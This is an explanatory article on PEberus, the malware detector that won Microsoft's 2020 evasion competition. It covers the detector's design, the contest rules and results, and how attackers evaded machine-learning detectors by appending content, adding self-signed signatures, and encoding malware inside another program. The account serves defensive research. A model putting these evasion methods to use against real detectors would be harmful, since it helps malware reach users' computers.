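# PEberus, the malware detector by Erwin Quiring and colleagues that won the defender challenge of Microsoft's 2020 evasion competition

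## What did the 2020 competition ask of a malware detector?

PEberus is a program that decides whether a Windows file is malware. Erwin Quiring, Lukas Pirch, Michael Reimsbach, Daniel Arp and Konrad Rieck wrote it at the Technische Universität Braunschweig in Germany. In 2020 it won the defender challenge of the Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition, in which independent attackers altered real malware and tried to get it past the detectors. *Against All Odds* (2020) describes the system, which combines several defenses.

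The contest began in August 2019 at DEF CON, a hacker conference, with only an attack track. In the post *Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition*, the co-sponsor Endgame, a security company that later joined Elastic, asked contestants to alter 50 malicious files so that up to three detectors would miss them while every file kept working. Contestants could read the code and parameters of all three detectors. These were the standard detector trained on Ember, a public dataset of file features; MalConv, a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes; and a version of MalConv that could use only evidence that a file was malicious, not evidence that it was benign. Endgame did not present them as finished products. The organizers had set the thresholds so that the detectors caught every contest sample, and at those settings the two neural networks misclassified more than half of all benign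 files as malware.

Several contestants got past all three detectors. Microsoft (2020) announced that in the 2020 competition, attackers would no longer be able to inspect the models, and a new defender challenge would let outsiders supply detectors for attackers to target.

### What a detector can read in a Windows program

Windows programs come in the Portable Executable (PE) format. A PE file begins with headers that specify, among other things, the type of processor the program needs, the size of its code and the address where execution starts. A table in the headers gives the name, position and size of each section. The sections contain the program's code, its data, resources such as icons and menus, and the list of functions it imports from libraries. When a user starts the program, the Windows loader reads the headers and maps the sections into memory.

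Two less conspicuous regions of a file matter for this contest. A section takes up a whole number of fixed-size blocks on disk, so there is usually padding between the end of its content and the start of the next section. *EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018), the paper that introduced the dataset, prints the record of one file whose code section has 3,270 bytes of content but occupies 3,584 bytes on disk, leaving 314 bytes of padding. A file can also carry extra data after its last section, where some installers keep the files they will unpack. The loader does not map this data into memory as part of the program.

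A detector can examine all of this without running the program. Judging a file from its contents alone is called static analysis. Dynamic analysis judges a file from what it does when run or emulated in an isolated environment. No static method can be right about every possible program, as Anderson and Roth note, but static analysis can stop malware before it runs.

Ember is the usual starting point for static malware detection by machine learning. Anderson and Roth, then both at Endgame, released features from 1.1 million PE files, 900,000 for training and 200,000 for testing. They did not release the files because copyright protects many benign programs and malware is dangerous to share. Their software reduces each file to eight groups of features.

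| Group | What it records | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| General information | File size, numbers of imported and exported functions, presence of a signature, resources or debug data | PE structure |
| Header information | Timestamp, target machine, version numbers, sizes of code and headers | PE structure |
| Imported functions | Libraries and functions the program uses | PE structure |
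| Exported functions | Functions the file offers to other programs | PE structure |
| Section information | Name, size, entropy and properties of each section | PE structure |
| Byte histogram | How often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs | Raw bytes |
| Byte-entropy histogram | Which byte values occur in regular and which in random-looking stretches | Raw bytes |
| String information | Number and average length of readable strings, counts of web addresses, file paths and registry keys | Raw bytes |

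Entropy here measures how unpredictable a stretch of bytes is. Compressed or encrypted data scores high, and plain text scores much lower.

A learning algorithm needs the same number of inputs for every file, but one program may import ten functions and another a thousand. Ember handles this by hashing, in which a fixed rule assigns each function name to one of 1,024 slots and each library name to one of 256, however many names there are. The first version of Ember turned each file into 2,351 numbers, more than half of which describe imports. A second version followed in 2018. According to *Machine Learning for Detecting Malware in PE Files* (2022), its main change was a ninth group of numbers, which describes the data directories (the pointers in the header to tables such as imports and resources) and brought the total to 2,381.

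The standard Ember detector feeds these numbers to gradient boosted decision trees. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to feature values, such as whether the file is larger than some size, and ends in a number. Boosting trains the trees one after another, each to correct the errors of those before it, and adds up their outputs to get a score. Anderson and Roth used 100 trees with 31 end points each and did no tuning. The model caught over 98.2% of the malware at a threshold that wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the benign test files, and about 93% at a threshold that wrongly flagged fewer than 0.1%. MalConv, with roughly a hundred times as many parameters, did slightly worse at both settings.

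Those figures somewhat overstate how good the detector is. Ember's labels are based on VirusTotal, a service that scans files with dozens of antivirus products. A file counted as malicious only if more than 40 products had flagged it, and as benign only if none had. Anderson and Roth themselves call the dataset relatively easy. In *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) released a successor with more than 3.2 million files in six formats. It includes a separate set of 6,315 malicious files that every product on VirusTotal missed at first. But none of these test sets contains files altered to evade a particular detector.

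### Altering a program without breaking it

In an evasion attack on a malware detector, the attacker changes a malicious file so that the detector classifies it as benign while the file still works. Most research on evasion attacks has dealt with images, where a slight change to many pixels can make a classifier mislabel a picture that looks the same to a person. A PE file is also a sequence of bytes, but as Endgame pointed out in 2019, changing one byte may corrupt the format or stop the program from working.

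The attacker also has to turn altered features back into a real file, a difficulty that *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, by Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), describes formally. If *z* is a file and φ is the procedure that turns files into features, the detector receives only the vector *x* = φ(*z*). An attacker who knows the model can look for a change δ such that the detector classifies *x* + δ as benign. The attacker then needs a real file *z*′ whose features φ(*z*′) equal *x* + δ, or come close to it, but φ cannot be inverted. Many different files share one byte histogram, because a histogram discards the order of the bytes. Other combinations of features belong to no file at all, such as a record that counts 41 imported functions in one group and lists none in another.

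So the attacker has to change the file itself and accept the resulting changes to its features. Pierazzi and colleagues call the unplanned changes side-effect features. For example, adding an imported function raises the import count, but also changes the file's bytes and perhaps the size of a section. Any of these changes may move the detector's score toward "malicious".

They list four constraints that an attack of this kind has to respect:

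- the changes the attacker is able to make;
- the behavior that must survive them;
- how plausible the result looks to a person;
- whether the changes withstand any cleaning of the file before the model sees it.

The requirement to preserve behavior is also hard to check, since no general procedure can decide whether two programs do the same thing. Pierazzi and colleagues instead treat two programs as equivalent if both pass the same tests, and the contest also relied on tests.

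All this makes evasion laborious, but it still isn't rare. One reason is the semantic gap, which is the difference between what a detector reads in a file and what the computer uses when it runs the file. For example, Windows does not load data after the last section with the program, and the program behaves the same with or without it, but Ember's byte histogram counts that data too. Two files that do the same thing can therefore have different features and may get different verdicts.

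The problem is older than Ember. In 2012 Jana and Shmatikov, in *Abusing File Processing in Malware Detectors for Fun and Profit*, tested 36 antivirus scanners and found 45 ways to exploit differences between how a scanner reads a file and how the system that opens it does. Every scanner was vulnerable, even though the attacks changed only the descriptive data around the malicious content. Jana and Shmatikov doubted that better file-reading code would close the gap, because formats leave many details open and real systems tolerate malformed files. A detector would have to copy the quirks of every program it protects.

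### The rules for defenders and attackers

Microsoft sponsored the 2020 contest. The security company CUJO AI (2020) developed and hosted the platform, VMRay supplied the sandbox (an isolated environment for running suspicious files), and the testing firm MRG Effitas was also a partner. Hyrum Anderson, a co-author of the Ember paper who was by then at Microsoft, and a colleague now at CUJO AI had designed the 2019 contest and organized this one too.

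The defender challenge ran from June 15 to July 23. Entrants had to submit a working detector for the organizers to run on their own machines. According to *Against All Odds*, a detector was admitted only if it wrongly flagged at most 1% of benign files (its false positive rate), detected at least 90% of malware, and returned a verdict within five seconds. Entrants could choose their own training data and method.

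The limit on false positives rules out the simplest defense, calling nearly everything malware. The two neural networks of 2019, at their contest settings, would have exceeded it by a wide margin. For ordinary malware, the conditions were modest, since the untuned Ember model of 2018 meets both percentages on its own test files. A commercial product would need a false positive rate much lower than 1%, because that rate means 100 false alarms on a computer with 10,000 programs. Microsoft itself called the permitted rates "moderate". The five-second limit probably mattered more to the design, because it leaves little time to watch a program run and so favors static analysis.

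The attackers' part of the competition ran from August 6 to September 18. They received 50 malware samples and faced three detectors: the Ember model and the two valid entries from the defender challenge, one of them PEberus. They had black-box access to the two entries, meaning they could submit a file and see a yes-or-no verdict but could not inspect the model. Without a numerical score, they could not tell whether a change had helped unless it flipped the verdict.

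The Ember model was an exception, since anyone could download and study it. That may have helped attackers against the other two, because malware that evades one model often evades another that the attacker has never seen. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) notes this effect in its review of such attacks.

CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes* (2020) gives the remaining rules. The attacker with the most successful evasions won, and ties went to whoever had sent the detectors the fewest queries. Contestants responded by submitting files more slowly and, it seemed to the organizers, more cautiously than the year before. Files could not exceed 2 MiB because larger ones slowed the detectors down, but the limit also capped how much harmless material an attacker could add.

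Each altered file also had to pass a sandbox check to confirm that it still did what the original did. To make this check possible, the organizers had picked samples that leave consistent traces when they run. During the last five days, a programming error made the system accept every file as working, even one that crashed, and CUJO AI had to correct the attackers' ranking after the competition closed.

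The organizers chose the 50 samples between the two stages, and took only malware that all three detectors already caught. A sample could therefore evade a detector only if an attacker changed it. The attack stage also could not measure how much ordinary malware PEberus misses, because the organizers had excluded any sample it missed.

The prizes were small. The winner of each challenge received $2,500 in credits for Microsoft's cloud service and the runner-up $500, and both had to publish their methods. Publication served Microsoft's aims for the contest, which were to bring countermeasures into the open and to show defenders the range of ways malware can evade machine learning. Endgame had argued in 2019 that hiding a detector's weaknesses does not make it secure. Quiring's team met the publication requirement in October 2020 with *Against All Odds*.

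## How does PEberus decide that a file is malware?

PEberus runs up to ten checks on a file and classifies it as malware if any of them flags it. Three checks look for signs of tampering, six are classifiers that analyze the program itself, and the last compares the file with those PEberus has already classified as malware. Most of the ideas behind these checks predate the contest. The team mainly chose and combined them to counter a particular attacker.

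### The changes and the search

In *Against All Odds*, Quiring's team splits an evasion attack into two problems. The attacker needs changes that leave the program working and a way to search for a combination of them that gets past the detector.

Attackers still make such changes in much the same places. *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (2026) lists the headers, newly added sections, the padding between sections and data appended after the last section. An attacker can put a lot of data there without changing the malicious instructions.

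An attacker who knows that a file has room for extra data still has to work out what to add and how much. They can submit a version to the detector, look at the verdict and adjust, or they can work against the public Ember model and hope that the result carries over to the detector.

A defender can therefore interfere with either the attacker's changes or the search. Nine of PEberus's checks target the changes, making them either easy to spot or useless. The tenth makes the search harder by keeping a record of earlier files.

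### Signs of tampering

PEberus first applies its semantic gap detectors, one of which examines the padding between sections. Compilers normally fill this padding with zeros, so other content there suggests that someone has used the space.

Another detector measures how much of the file lies after the last section. The survey *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (2021) describes this check as the ratio of the appended part to the whole file. For example, if an attacker appended 1,200 KB of harmless text to a 300 KB program, the appended part would make up 80% of the file. Some legitimate installers look like this too, so the check has to allow a fair amount of appended data and flag only extreme cases. *Against All Odds* gives no numeric thresholds.

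PEberus also includes a detector for duplicate sections. An ordinary program has little need for two copies of the same section, but an attacker who has to add a lot of harmless material may use the same piece repeatedly.

None of these three detectors checks whether the program is harmful, so unaltered malware can pass them all and an oddly built benign program can fail. Their one advantage over a learned model is that adding more harmless material to the places they check makes an alarm more likely. They don't detect material added in an ordinary new section, so the classifiers must handle that case.

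### Four variations on Ember

If the file has raised no alarm so far, it goes to the six classifiers. Four of them are gradient boosted decision trees that use Ember features, like the standard Ember detector. The team trained them on the 2017 or the 2018 Ember corpus and withheld certain features or bytes so that particular changes to a file would have less effect.

Ignoring features that an attacker can easily change can make a detector harder to evade. Ember's header group, for example, includes the timestamp stored in the file. The timestamp may well help to separate ordinary malware from ordinary benign software, but an attacker can set it to any value and the program will still run. A model trained without the timestamp loses a little information, but an attacker gains nothing by changing it.

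The byte histogram has a different weakness. Anderson and Roth convert its counts to proportions before training, since file size is already a separate feature, so every byte an attacker adds reduces the share of all the other byte values. With enough harmless content added, a malicious file's histogram comes to resemble that of the added content. A model without the histogram avoids this problem, although the addition still changes other features, such as file size.

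A detector can also discard data that Windows does not load with the program before it computes any features. This narrows the semantic gap directly, because anything an attacker has put in that data no longer affects the result.

Training on different corpora also makes the models differ. According to Elastic, which maintained the dataset, the 2018 corpus covers a million files that its creators chose to be harder for learning algorithms to classify than the 2017 files. Models trained on different examples make somewhat different mistakes, so a change that fools one may not fool another. But all four are tree models that use the same family of features, so a change to something they all rely on, such as the list of imported functions, can shift all four scores at once.

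### A model that ignores benign evidence

The fifth classifier is a monotonic model that works on skipgrams. Both terms need some explanation.

An *n*-gram is a run of *n* consecutive items. In the byte sequence A B C D, the 2-grams are AB, BC and CD. A skipgram may leave gaps. If a gap of one item is allowed, the same sequence also yields AC and BD. Skipgrams are harder to break up. Inserting an item between A and B removes the 2-gram AB, but a skipgram that allows a one-item gap still matches.

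In a monotonic model, raising a feature value never lowers the malware score. Formally, if *x* and *x*′ are the feature vectors of two files and *x*ᵢ ≤ *x*′ᵢ for every feature *i*, then *f*(*x*) ≤ *f*(*x*′), where *f* is the model's scoring function. An attacker who can only increase the features therefore cannot lower the score, no matter how many changes they make or how well they know the model.

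Incer, Theodorides and colleagues proposed this as a defense against evasion in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (2018). They noticed that many features are easy to change in one direction and hard to change in the other. Anyone can add an unused import to a program, but removing one that the program needs may break it. Some features have to be reversed so that the easy change raises their value. A signature from a trusted company is easy to remove and hard to obtain, so they recorded its absence as 1 and its presence as 0. They dropped features that an attacker could easily change in both directions.

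They built their model from boosted trees. During training, the algorithm bounds the values a tree may return, so that the branch for a higher feature value never leads to a lower score than the branch for a lower feature value.

The guarantee depends on how the features measure a file. Suppose a malicious pattern occurs 10 times among 1,000 patterns, and an attacker adds 1,000 benign ones:

| | Before | After |
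|---|---|---|
| Occurrences of the malicious pattern | 10 | 10 |
| All patterns in the file | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Relative frequency of the malicious pattern | 1% | 0.5% |

The relative frequency halves, and a model that uses it may lower its score even if the model is monotonic. The count stays at 10. The additions can raise other counts, but that cannot lower the score of a monotonic model that uses counts.

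Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) showed in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* that the robustness of a monotonic model depends heavily on its features. They ran eight automated attacks on 200 malware samples that each model had detected. With Ember features, ordinary boosted trees withstood every attack on 75.0% of the samples, and monotonic trees on 73.5%. The monotonic constraint didn't help because Ember includes features, such as histograms, that an attacker can lower by adding content to the file. With 40 features chosen because an attacker could hardly reduce them, no attack got past the monotonic trees. Skipgrams suit a monotonic model better than Ember's features do, as long as the model uses their presence or number and not their share of the file.

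Quiring's team trained its monotonic model on 22,000 files, far fewer than the hundreds of thousands in Ember. The team couldn't use Ember for this model because it contains only precomputed features, and extracting skipgrams requires the original files.

Monotonicity reduces accuracy in the absence of attacks, because the model cannot treat anything in a file as evidence that the file is benign. In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) describe the extreme case, where a malicious program differs from benign ones only in what it lacks. A monotonic model cannot flag that program without also flagging the benign ones. They tested detectors on Android apps over 30 months. Their monotonic boosted trees were immune to all five attacks, which worked by adding benign code, but did much worse than ordinary trees when nobody was attacking.

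| Comparison | Measure | Ordinary trees | Monotonic trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incer and colleagues, Windows files | Malware detected at about 1% false positives | 74.6% | 61.9% |
| Gimenez and colleagues, Ember features | AUC | 97.5% | 92.7% |
| Gimenez and colleagues, 40 selected features | AUC | 92.3% | 76.2% |
| Herzog and colleagues, Android apps | F1 | 38.1% | 23.9% |

AUC is the chance that a random malicious file scores higher than a random benign one, so guessing gives 50%. F1 combines the share of malware that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The numbers come from different data, so they can't be compared between rows. None of them measures PEberus's own skipgram model. Incer and colleagues gave their ordinary model more features, which accounts for part of the gap in the top row.

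Making a detector monotonic may now reduce its detection performance less than it used to. Herzog and colleagues designed a monotonic detector that reached an F1 of 38.4%, slightly above the ordinary trees, though its unconstrained counterpart reached 48.1%.

With losses of this size, a monotonic model makes more sense alongside ordinary models than in place of them. Microsoft had been using monotonic models this way in its antivirus product since late 2018. They caught less malware overall than the ordinary models, but one of them blocked malware that nothing else had stopped on about 200,000 devices a month. The contest also required detectors to catch 90% of malware to be admitted, so a monotonic model that performed like the one by Incer and colleagues would have failed on its own.

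The guarantee covers additions only. If an attacker encrypts the malicious code, the telltale patterns disappear from the file and the score can fall.

### Signatures

The sixth classifier is a set of Yara rules, which malware analysts write by hand, and uses no machine learning. Each rule lists patterns, such as strings or byte sequences, and defines which of them a file must contain to match.

Rules like these recognize little besides known malware. Their false positives are also hard to control, since a rule has no threshold to raise. In *Demystifying the Role of Rule-based Detection in AI Systems for Windows Malware Detection*, Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2025) tested about 2,700 public rules, which detected 23% of the malware in their test set and wrongly flagged 0.96% of the benign files. That false positive rate would have been just under the 2020 contest's limit of 1%. Quiring's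 team kept only rules that never matched a benign file.

Signatures still complement the learned models well. If a rule matches a pattern in a malicious file, adding material elsewhere usually leaves the match intact. In the experiments by Ponte and colleagues, additions sometimes backfired. One rule had an exception for a certain benign program, but when an attack copied only parts of that program into malware, the exception did not apply and the rule fired.

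### Comparing a file with earlier submissions

The earlier checks examine each file on its own. The last check is a stateful defense, meaning that it compares each new submission with a record of earlier ones.

The approach comes from image recognition. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, observed that an attacker who can only see verdicts tends to submit a long series of very similar images. Their system stored every image that a user sent and measured each new image's average distance from its nearest neighbors in the store. If that distance was too small, the system treated the series as an attack and could close the user's account. Chen and colleagues set the threshold to flag 0.1% of ordinary training images.

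PEberus keeps a buffer of files that it has judged malicious. For each new file, it computes the distance to the files in the buffer, using histogram features and the L1 distance, which adds up the absolute differences between two lists of numbers:

*d*(*x*, *y*) = Σᵢ |*x*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ|

If the nearest stored file is closer than a fixed threshold, PEberus calls the new file malicious as well.

Adding a small amount of material to a file only slightly changes a histogram of proportions, such as Ember's byte histogram, so the altered file stays close to the original. If the added material makes up a share α of the altered file, the new histogram is (1 − α) times the old one plus α times the histogram of the added material, and its L1 distance from the old one is at most 2α. Adding 100 KB to a 900 KB file makes α equal to 0.1, so the distance is at most 0.2, whereas two histograms with no byte value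 in common are 2 apart. A higher distance threshold flags larger alterations, but also more benign files that happen to resemble something in the buffer.

This check suited the contest because the organizers had chosen samples that every detector already caught, so an attacker who began by submitting an original added it to PEberus's buffer. Each failed attempt added another file that later versions had to differ from. If an attacker submitted a finished file without first trying anything like it, the buffer would contain no similar file to compare it with. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect such attacks either.

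Unlike Chen and colleagues, Quiring's team did not store submissions that the detector considered benign. Two releases of the same program, or two installers made with the same tool, can have almost identical histograms. If PEberus had stored the first, it would have flagged the second, and false positives would have accumulated. But PEberus also keeps no record of malicious files that it mistakes for benign, so this check cannot recognize close copies of them.

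### One alarm is enough

PEberus takes the maximum of its ten components' verdicts, so it labels a file malicious if any one of them does. An attacker has to get past all ten with the same file, and a change that helps against one may trigger another. For example, appending harmless data might lower a tree model's score but trigger the check on appended data. Under a majority vote, a file could get through even if several components flagged it. The maximum rule also gives an attacker less information, because a verdict of "malicious" doesn't reveal which component flagged the file.

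The price is that false alarms accumulate too. Suppose each of the ten components wrongly flags 0.1% of benign files. These figures are invented, but they show how tight the contest's limit was:

- If the components all flag the same files, PEberus as a whole wrongly flags 0.1%.
- If their errors are independent, the total is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 0.996%.
- If no two components ever flag the same benign file, the total is exactly 1%, the most the contest allowed.

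Real detectors fall somewhere in between. Incer and colleagues combined an ordinary model and a monotonic one by the same rule. In one setting, the two models had false positive rates of 0.79% and 0.42%, which add up to 1.21%, but the combination's rate was 1.00% because both models wrongly flagged some of the same files. The combination detected 71.9% of the malware, compared with 69.4% for the ordinary model and 51.4% for the monotonic one.

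So the more components a defender adds, the stricter each has to be. With ten components and a 1% limit on false positives, the components can average only about 0.1% each, unless their errors overlap. A stricter threshold usually makes a component miss more malware. The stateful defense can also produce more false positives as its buffer fills, because each stored file is one more that a benign program might happen to resemble.

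The five-second limit also led the team to leave out dynamic analysis. This reduced the system's diversity, because a program's behavior is a different kind of evidence from the bytes in its file. All ten components of PEberus analyze the file without running it, so none of them can examine code that a program decrypts only after it starts.

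## How well did PEberus resist the attackers, and what got through?

PEberus won the defender challenge by a wide margin. Quiring's team reports in *Against All Odds* that 23% of the attackers' validated files got past it, compared with 58% for the other valid entry, needforspeed, and 94% for the standard Ember model. But one group of attackers got working versions of all 50 malware samples past PEberus.

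That group had also built needforspeed. Its members, Fabrício Ceschin, Marcus Botacin and their colleagues at the Federal University of Paraná in Brazil, entered both halves of the contest and finished second as defenders and first as attackers. Their detector is a random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many separately trained decision trees. They trained it on 1.6 million Ember records, using features they thought attackers would find hard to change. Their 2020 paper, *No Need to Teach New Tricks to Old Malware*, describes both the detector and the attack. It uses the contest name domumpqb for the third detector and cites the paper by Quiring's team for it, so domumpqb is PEberus.

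### What the percentages measure

The contest scored each defender by relative evasion rate, the share of all attackers' validated files that got past its detector. SECRET (2020), the Paraná group's blog, gives the counts.

| Detector | Files that got past it | Relative evasion rate |
|---|---|---|
| PEberus | 65 | 23% |
| needforspeed | 165 | 58% |
| Ember model | 270 | 94% |

These counts and percentages are consistent only if the pool held 286 files. With 285 files, Ember's rate would round to 95%, and with 287, needforspeed's would round to 57%.

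The organizers validated a file only if it had got past at least one detector, so the 23% figure excludes attempts that failed against all three. An altered file's chance of getting past PEberus was probably much lower than 23%. CUJO AI counted 5,654 checks across the three detectors. If PEberus carried out a third of them, its 65 failures come to about 3.4% of its checks.

The rate also depends on who attacked. Only five contestants got a working file past any detector. If each had contributed one version of each sample, the pool would hold at most 250 files. It is larger, so it must include several versions of some samples from the same attacker, and attackers who contributed more versions had more influence on the rate.

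At least 50 of the 65 files that got past PEberus came from Ceschin's team. If the same 50 files also beat the other two detectors, as the team's account suggests, removing them would shrink the pool to 236 files and leave evasion rates of 6% for PEberus, 49% for needforspeed and 93% for Ember. The order would stay the same, but PEberus's rate would fall to about a quarter of what it was without that one team. Another team as skilled as Ceschin's could have raised it just as sharply.

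The results for needforspeed show the same dependence. Before the contest, its developers tested it on 594 altered files from 2019, and about 11% got past it. In 2020 the figure was 58%.

### Three attacks on PEberus

One attack used a genetic search to choose benign content to add to the malware. The search generated many variants, kept the most successful, and recombined and altered them to produce the next round. None of the resulting files got past PEberus. Quiring's team had designed several of its checks to counter added content.

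Another attack added digital signatures made with self-signed certificates. A signature normally shows which company released a program, and a recognized authority vouches for that company's certificate, but only the signer vouches for a self-signed one. Ember's features record whether a file has a signature, but not whether the signature is trustworthy. According to *Against All Odds*, 18% of the files with self-signed certificates got past PEberus.

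The contestant who finished second as an attacker used this method and described it in Embrace The Red's *Participating in the Microsoft Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition*. In one example, the signature nearly doubled the file's size, from 0.12 to 0.23 MB, and the Ember model's malware score fell from 0.9999 to 0.30. SECRET suspected that the text inside the signatures had misled needforspeed, so this may partly be another case of added content rather than an effect of the signature itself. The contestant saw the large drops in score mainly on the Ember model, so the 18% may reflect how well success against Ember carried over to PEberus. Signatures tuned to PEberus might have done better.

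Ceschin's team encoded the malicious program and hid it inside another program, and all 50 of its samples got past PEberus. The outer program decodes the malware only when run. Until then, a static detector cannot recognize the malware's strings, byte patterns or list of imported functions. The detector can examine the outer program, but that may look ordinary.

The encoded data also usually did not stand out to a detector that treats sections with very high entropy as suspicious. Ceschin and colleagues compared the highest section entropy in each altered file with that of the original malware, and the two were equal in most cases because the originals already had high-entropy sections. Many harmless installers also contain compressed programs, and a detector that flagged them all would have trouble staying within the contest's 1% limit on false positives.

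Static analysis could do somewhat better than it did here by looking for files embedded in a program, extracting them and trying to undo simple encodings. Ceschin and colleagues recommend this, but note that the contest's time limit made it difficult.

Antivirus products outside the contest shared this weakness. CUJO AI submitted ten of the original samples to VirusTotal, where on average 79% of the antivirus products flagged them. For the versions made by Ceschin's team, the average was 62%, although the team had not tried to evade any of those products.

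### How the winning attackers got there

Ceschin's team began by adding benign text and random data to the samples, much as it had done in 2019. These files got past Ember 36 times and past the team's own detector 8 times, but never past PEberus. Hiding the malware inside another program worked better, getting 21 samples past PEberus before the team had encoded anything.

The team's outer programs were all nearly the same, yet PEberus flagged some files and passed others. The team concluded that the hidden content, the only part that differed, must be triggering the detections, so it encoded that content. Attackers could work out roughly what PEberus was detecting by comparing verdicts across 50 samples, even without knowing which component had raised an alarm.

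The team needed 741 queries for 150 evasions (50 samples against three detectors). That is an average of 4.94 queries per evasion and about 15 per sample, although Ceschin and colleagues describe it as fewer than five per sample. They do not say how many of the queries went to PEberus.

The query count also leaves out much of the work. The team had written one of the three detectors and knew another from the year before, so only PEberus was completely unknown to it. It could also run files in its own sandbox and test them on its own copies of known models without using contest queries. CUJO AI afterwards advised future contestants that entering the defender challenge would improve their chances as attackers.

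### Gaps in the evidence

About 60 people registered, but PEberus had only one rival besides the Ember baseline. CUJO AI had hoped for more entries, though it acknowledged that it was asking volunteers for a working product of the kind companies sell.

The contest hardly tested the stateful defense, which is meant to catch long series of similar submissions. Because query counts broke ties, contestants had a reason to avoid such series. Ceschin's team spent about 15 queries per sample across all three detectors, and the runner-up officially used 162 queries for 47 evasions.

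The little evidence available does not favor the stateful defense. PEberus keeps a record of the files it flags, and it had flagged unencoded versions of up to 29 samples before Ceschin and colleagues encoded them. The encoded versions still got past it, likely because encoding changes a file's byte values and so moves its histogram away from that of the earlier version. Ceschin's team also found that its files had become more alike, because they shared so much of the outer program, and suggested that defenders could detect the attack by comparing files. PEberus already compared files, but it used histograms, and the team's matching tool works differently.

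Quiring's team does not report which component stopped which attack. The genetic search could have failed because of the monotonic model, the check on appended data, one of the Ember variants, or several of these together. To find out, someone would have to remove one component at a time and repeat the attacks. Without that test, the contest shows only that PEberus as a whole did better than two single-model detectors, not that all ten components were necessary or that their diversity explains the result.

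*Against All Odds* also gives no error rates for PEberus on unaltered files. The organizers had checked that it met the admission limits, but the exact rates matter for the comparison because a detector that flags files more readily is also harder to evade. If PEberus ran close to the 1% limit and needforspeed well below it, some of PEberus's lead came from a stricter setting rather than a better design.

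The figures for needforspeed do not settle this. Its developers report that their first version wrongly flagged 8.5% of benign files, and that requiring at least 80% confidence to call a file benign cut this rate to about 0.1%. That is hard to understand, since a stricter test for calling a file benign should produce more false alarms. SECRET also criticizes the contest's models for labeling most files from the Windows system folder as malware, but does not name the models. If PEberus was among them, it would have been useless on an ordinary computer despite passing the admission test.

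The validation fault, which let even broken files pass as working during the last five days, changed the attackers' ranking. At first, CUJO AI thought the winner was a contestant who took the lead in the final hours, apparently with fewer queries than Ceschin's team. It noticed the fault only when it received this contestant's solution, and the corrected ranking put Ceschin's team first. That team had uploaded its final files on September 6, before the fault arose. The contestant who used signatures had counted 84 evasions at the end of the contest, but the corrected list has 47 for second place.

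CUJO AI does not say whether it also corrected the defenders' counts, but it probably did. A late winner on the tie-break must have matched the maximum score, which would have added 50 evasions of PEberus to the 50 by Ceschin's team. The published total of 65 is too low to include both.

### Expertise and systematic search

Quiring's team concluded that most of the attacks relied on expert knowledge of malware rather than systematic methods for attacking a learning model. The results support this, since the genetic search, the most systematic of the three attacks, failed completely against PEberus. Two simple, well-known techniques, hiding one program inside another and encoding the hidden program, together got all 50 samples past it. Ceschin and colleagues make much the same point about their own attack, which they contrast with automated methods that use machine learning to generate altered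 files.

The team expected that as detectors became harder to beat with familiar tricks, attackers would have more reason to query them systematically and use an algorithm to search for weaknesses. Stateful defenses would then matter more than they did in 2020.

The next contest confirmed part of this forecast. CUJO AI's *Announcing the Winners of the 2021 MLSEC* (2021) reports almost 90,000 submissions against six detectors, and for the first time no attacker achieved a perfect score. The best detectors missed fewer than 0.2% of the submissions. That figure isn't comparable to PEberus's 23% because it covers all submissions, including those that failed against every detector.

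Ceschin and Botacin won again, with 196 evasions out of a possible 300, and needed only 600 queries, according to their paper *All You Need to Know to Win a Cybersecurity Adversarial Machine Learning Competition* (2021). Another contestant made 55,701 queries but came third, with 114 evasions. CUJO AI observed that the top attackers were also the top defenders, and attributed their slight edge to close knowledge of their own detectors.

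## Does combining defenses work against attackers who adapt?

Diversification, which means combining defenses that rely on different evidence, can turn several poor detectors into a good one if their errors are independent. For example, if six detectors with independent errors each miss half of all altered files, and a file gets through only if all six miss it, then (1/2)⁶ = 1/64 of altered files get through, or about 1.6%.

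How much combining detectors helps depends on how independent their misses are. If the six detectors all miss the same half of the files, together they do no better than one. An attacker who works out what the missed files have in common can then build every file that way and evade all six.

Repeated attempts also help the attacker, even when the defenses' errors are independent. An attacker who submits 100 versions of a program, each with a 1 in 64 chance of evading detection, has a 1 − (63/64)¹⁰⁰, or about 79%, chance of getting at least one through. A combination therefore needs defenses whose blind spots do not overlap, and limiting the number of attempts also helps.

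### Transfer between detectors

If two detectors have different blind spots, one should usually catch a file altered to evade the other. Salman, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples* with three detectors: MalConv, which reads raw bytes; a random forest using four groups of Ember features; and a detector that compares a short fingerprint of each file with stored fingerprints. They altered malware to evade one detector at a time and ran all three on the altered files.

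| Target of the attack | Detected by MalConv, before → after | Detected by Ember features, before → after | Detected by fingerprints, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 80% → 38% | 77% → 74% | 100% → 97% |
| Ember features | 84% → 84% | 60% → 46% | 100% → 96% |
| Fingerprints | 81% → 81% | 85% → 75% | 100% → 17% |

The rows cover different sets of files because the attack software could not process every file for every target. The fingerprint detector starts at 100% only because its store already contained the original files. In each row, the targeted detector's detection rate fell far more than those of the other two.

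Salman and colleagues then combined the three on a common set of 606 malicious and 101 benign files. When one alarm was enough to flag a file, as in PEberus, the combination caught at least 98.7% of the malware under each attack. But it flagged 40 of the 101 unaltered benign files, a rate about 40 times the contest's limit. The random forest alone accounted for 37 of these false alarms, so giving it a stricter threshold would have reduced them, but more malware would have been missed.

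A majority vote wrongly flagged only one benign file, but it was easier to evade. Its detection rate fell from 94% to 76% when the attack targeted MalConv, and to 54% when the attack targeted the fingerprints. The latter attack largely disabled the fingerprint detector, so most files counted as malware only if both other detectors flagged them.

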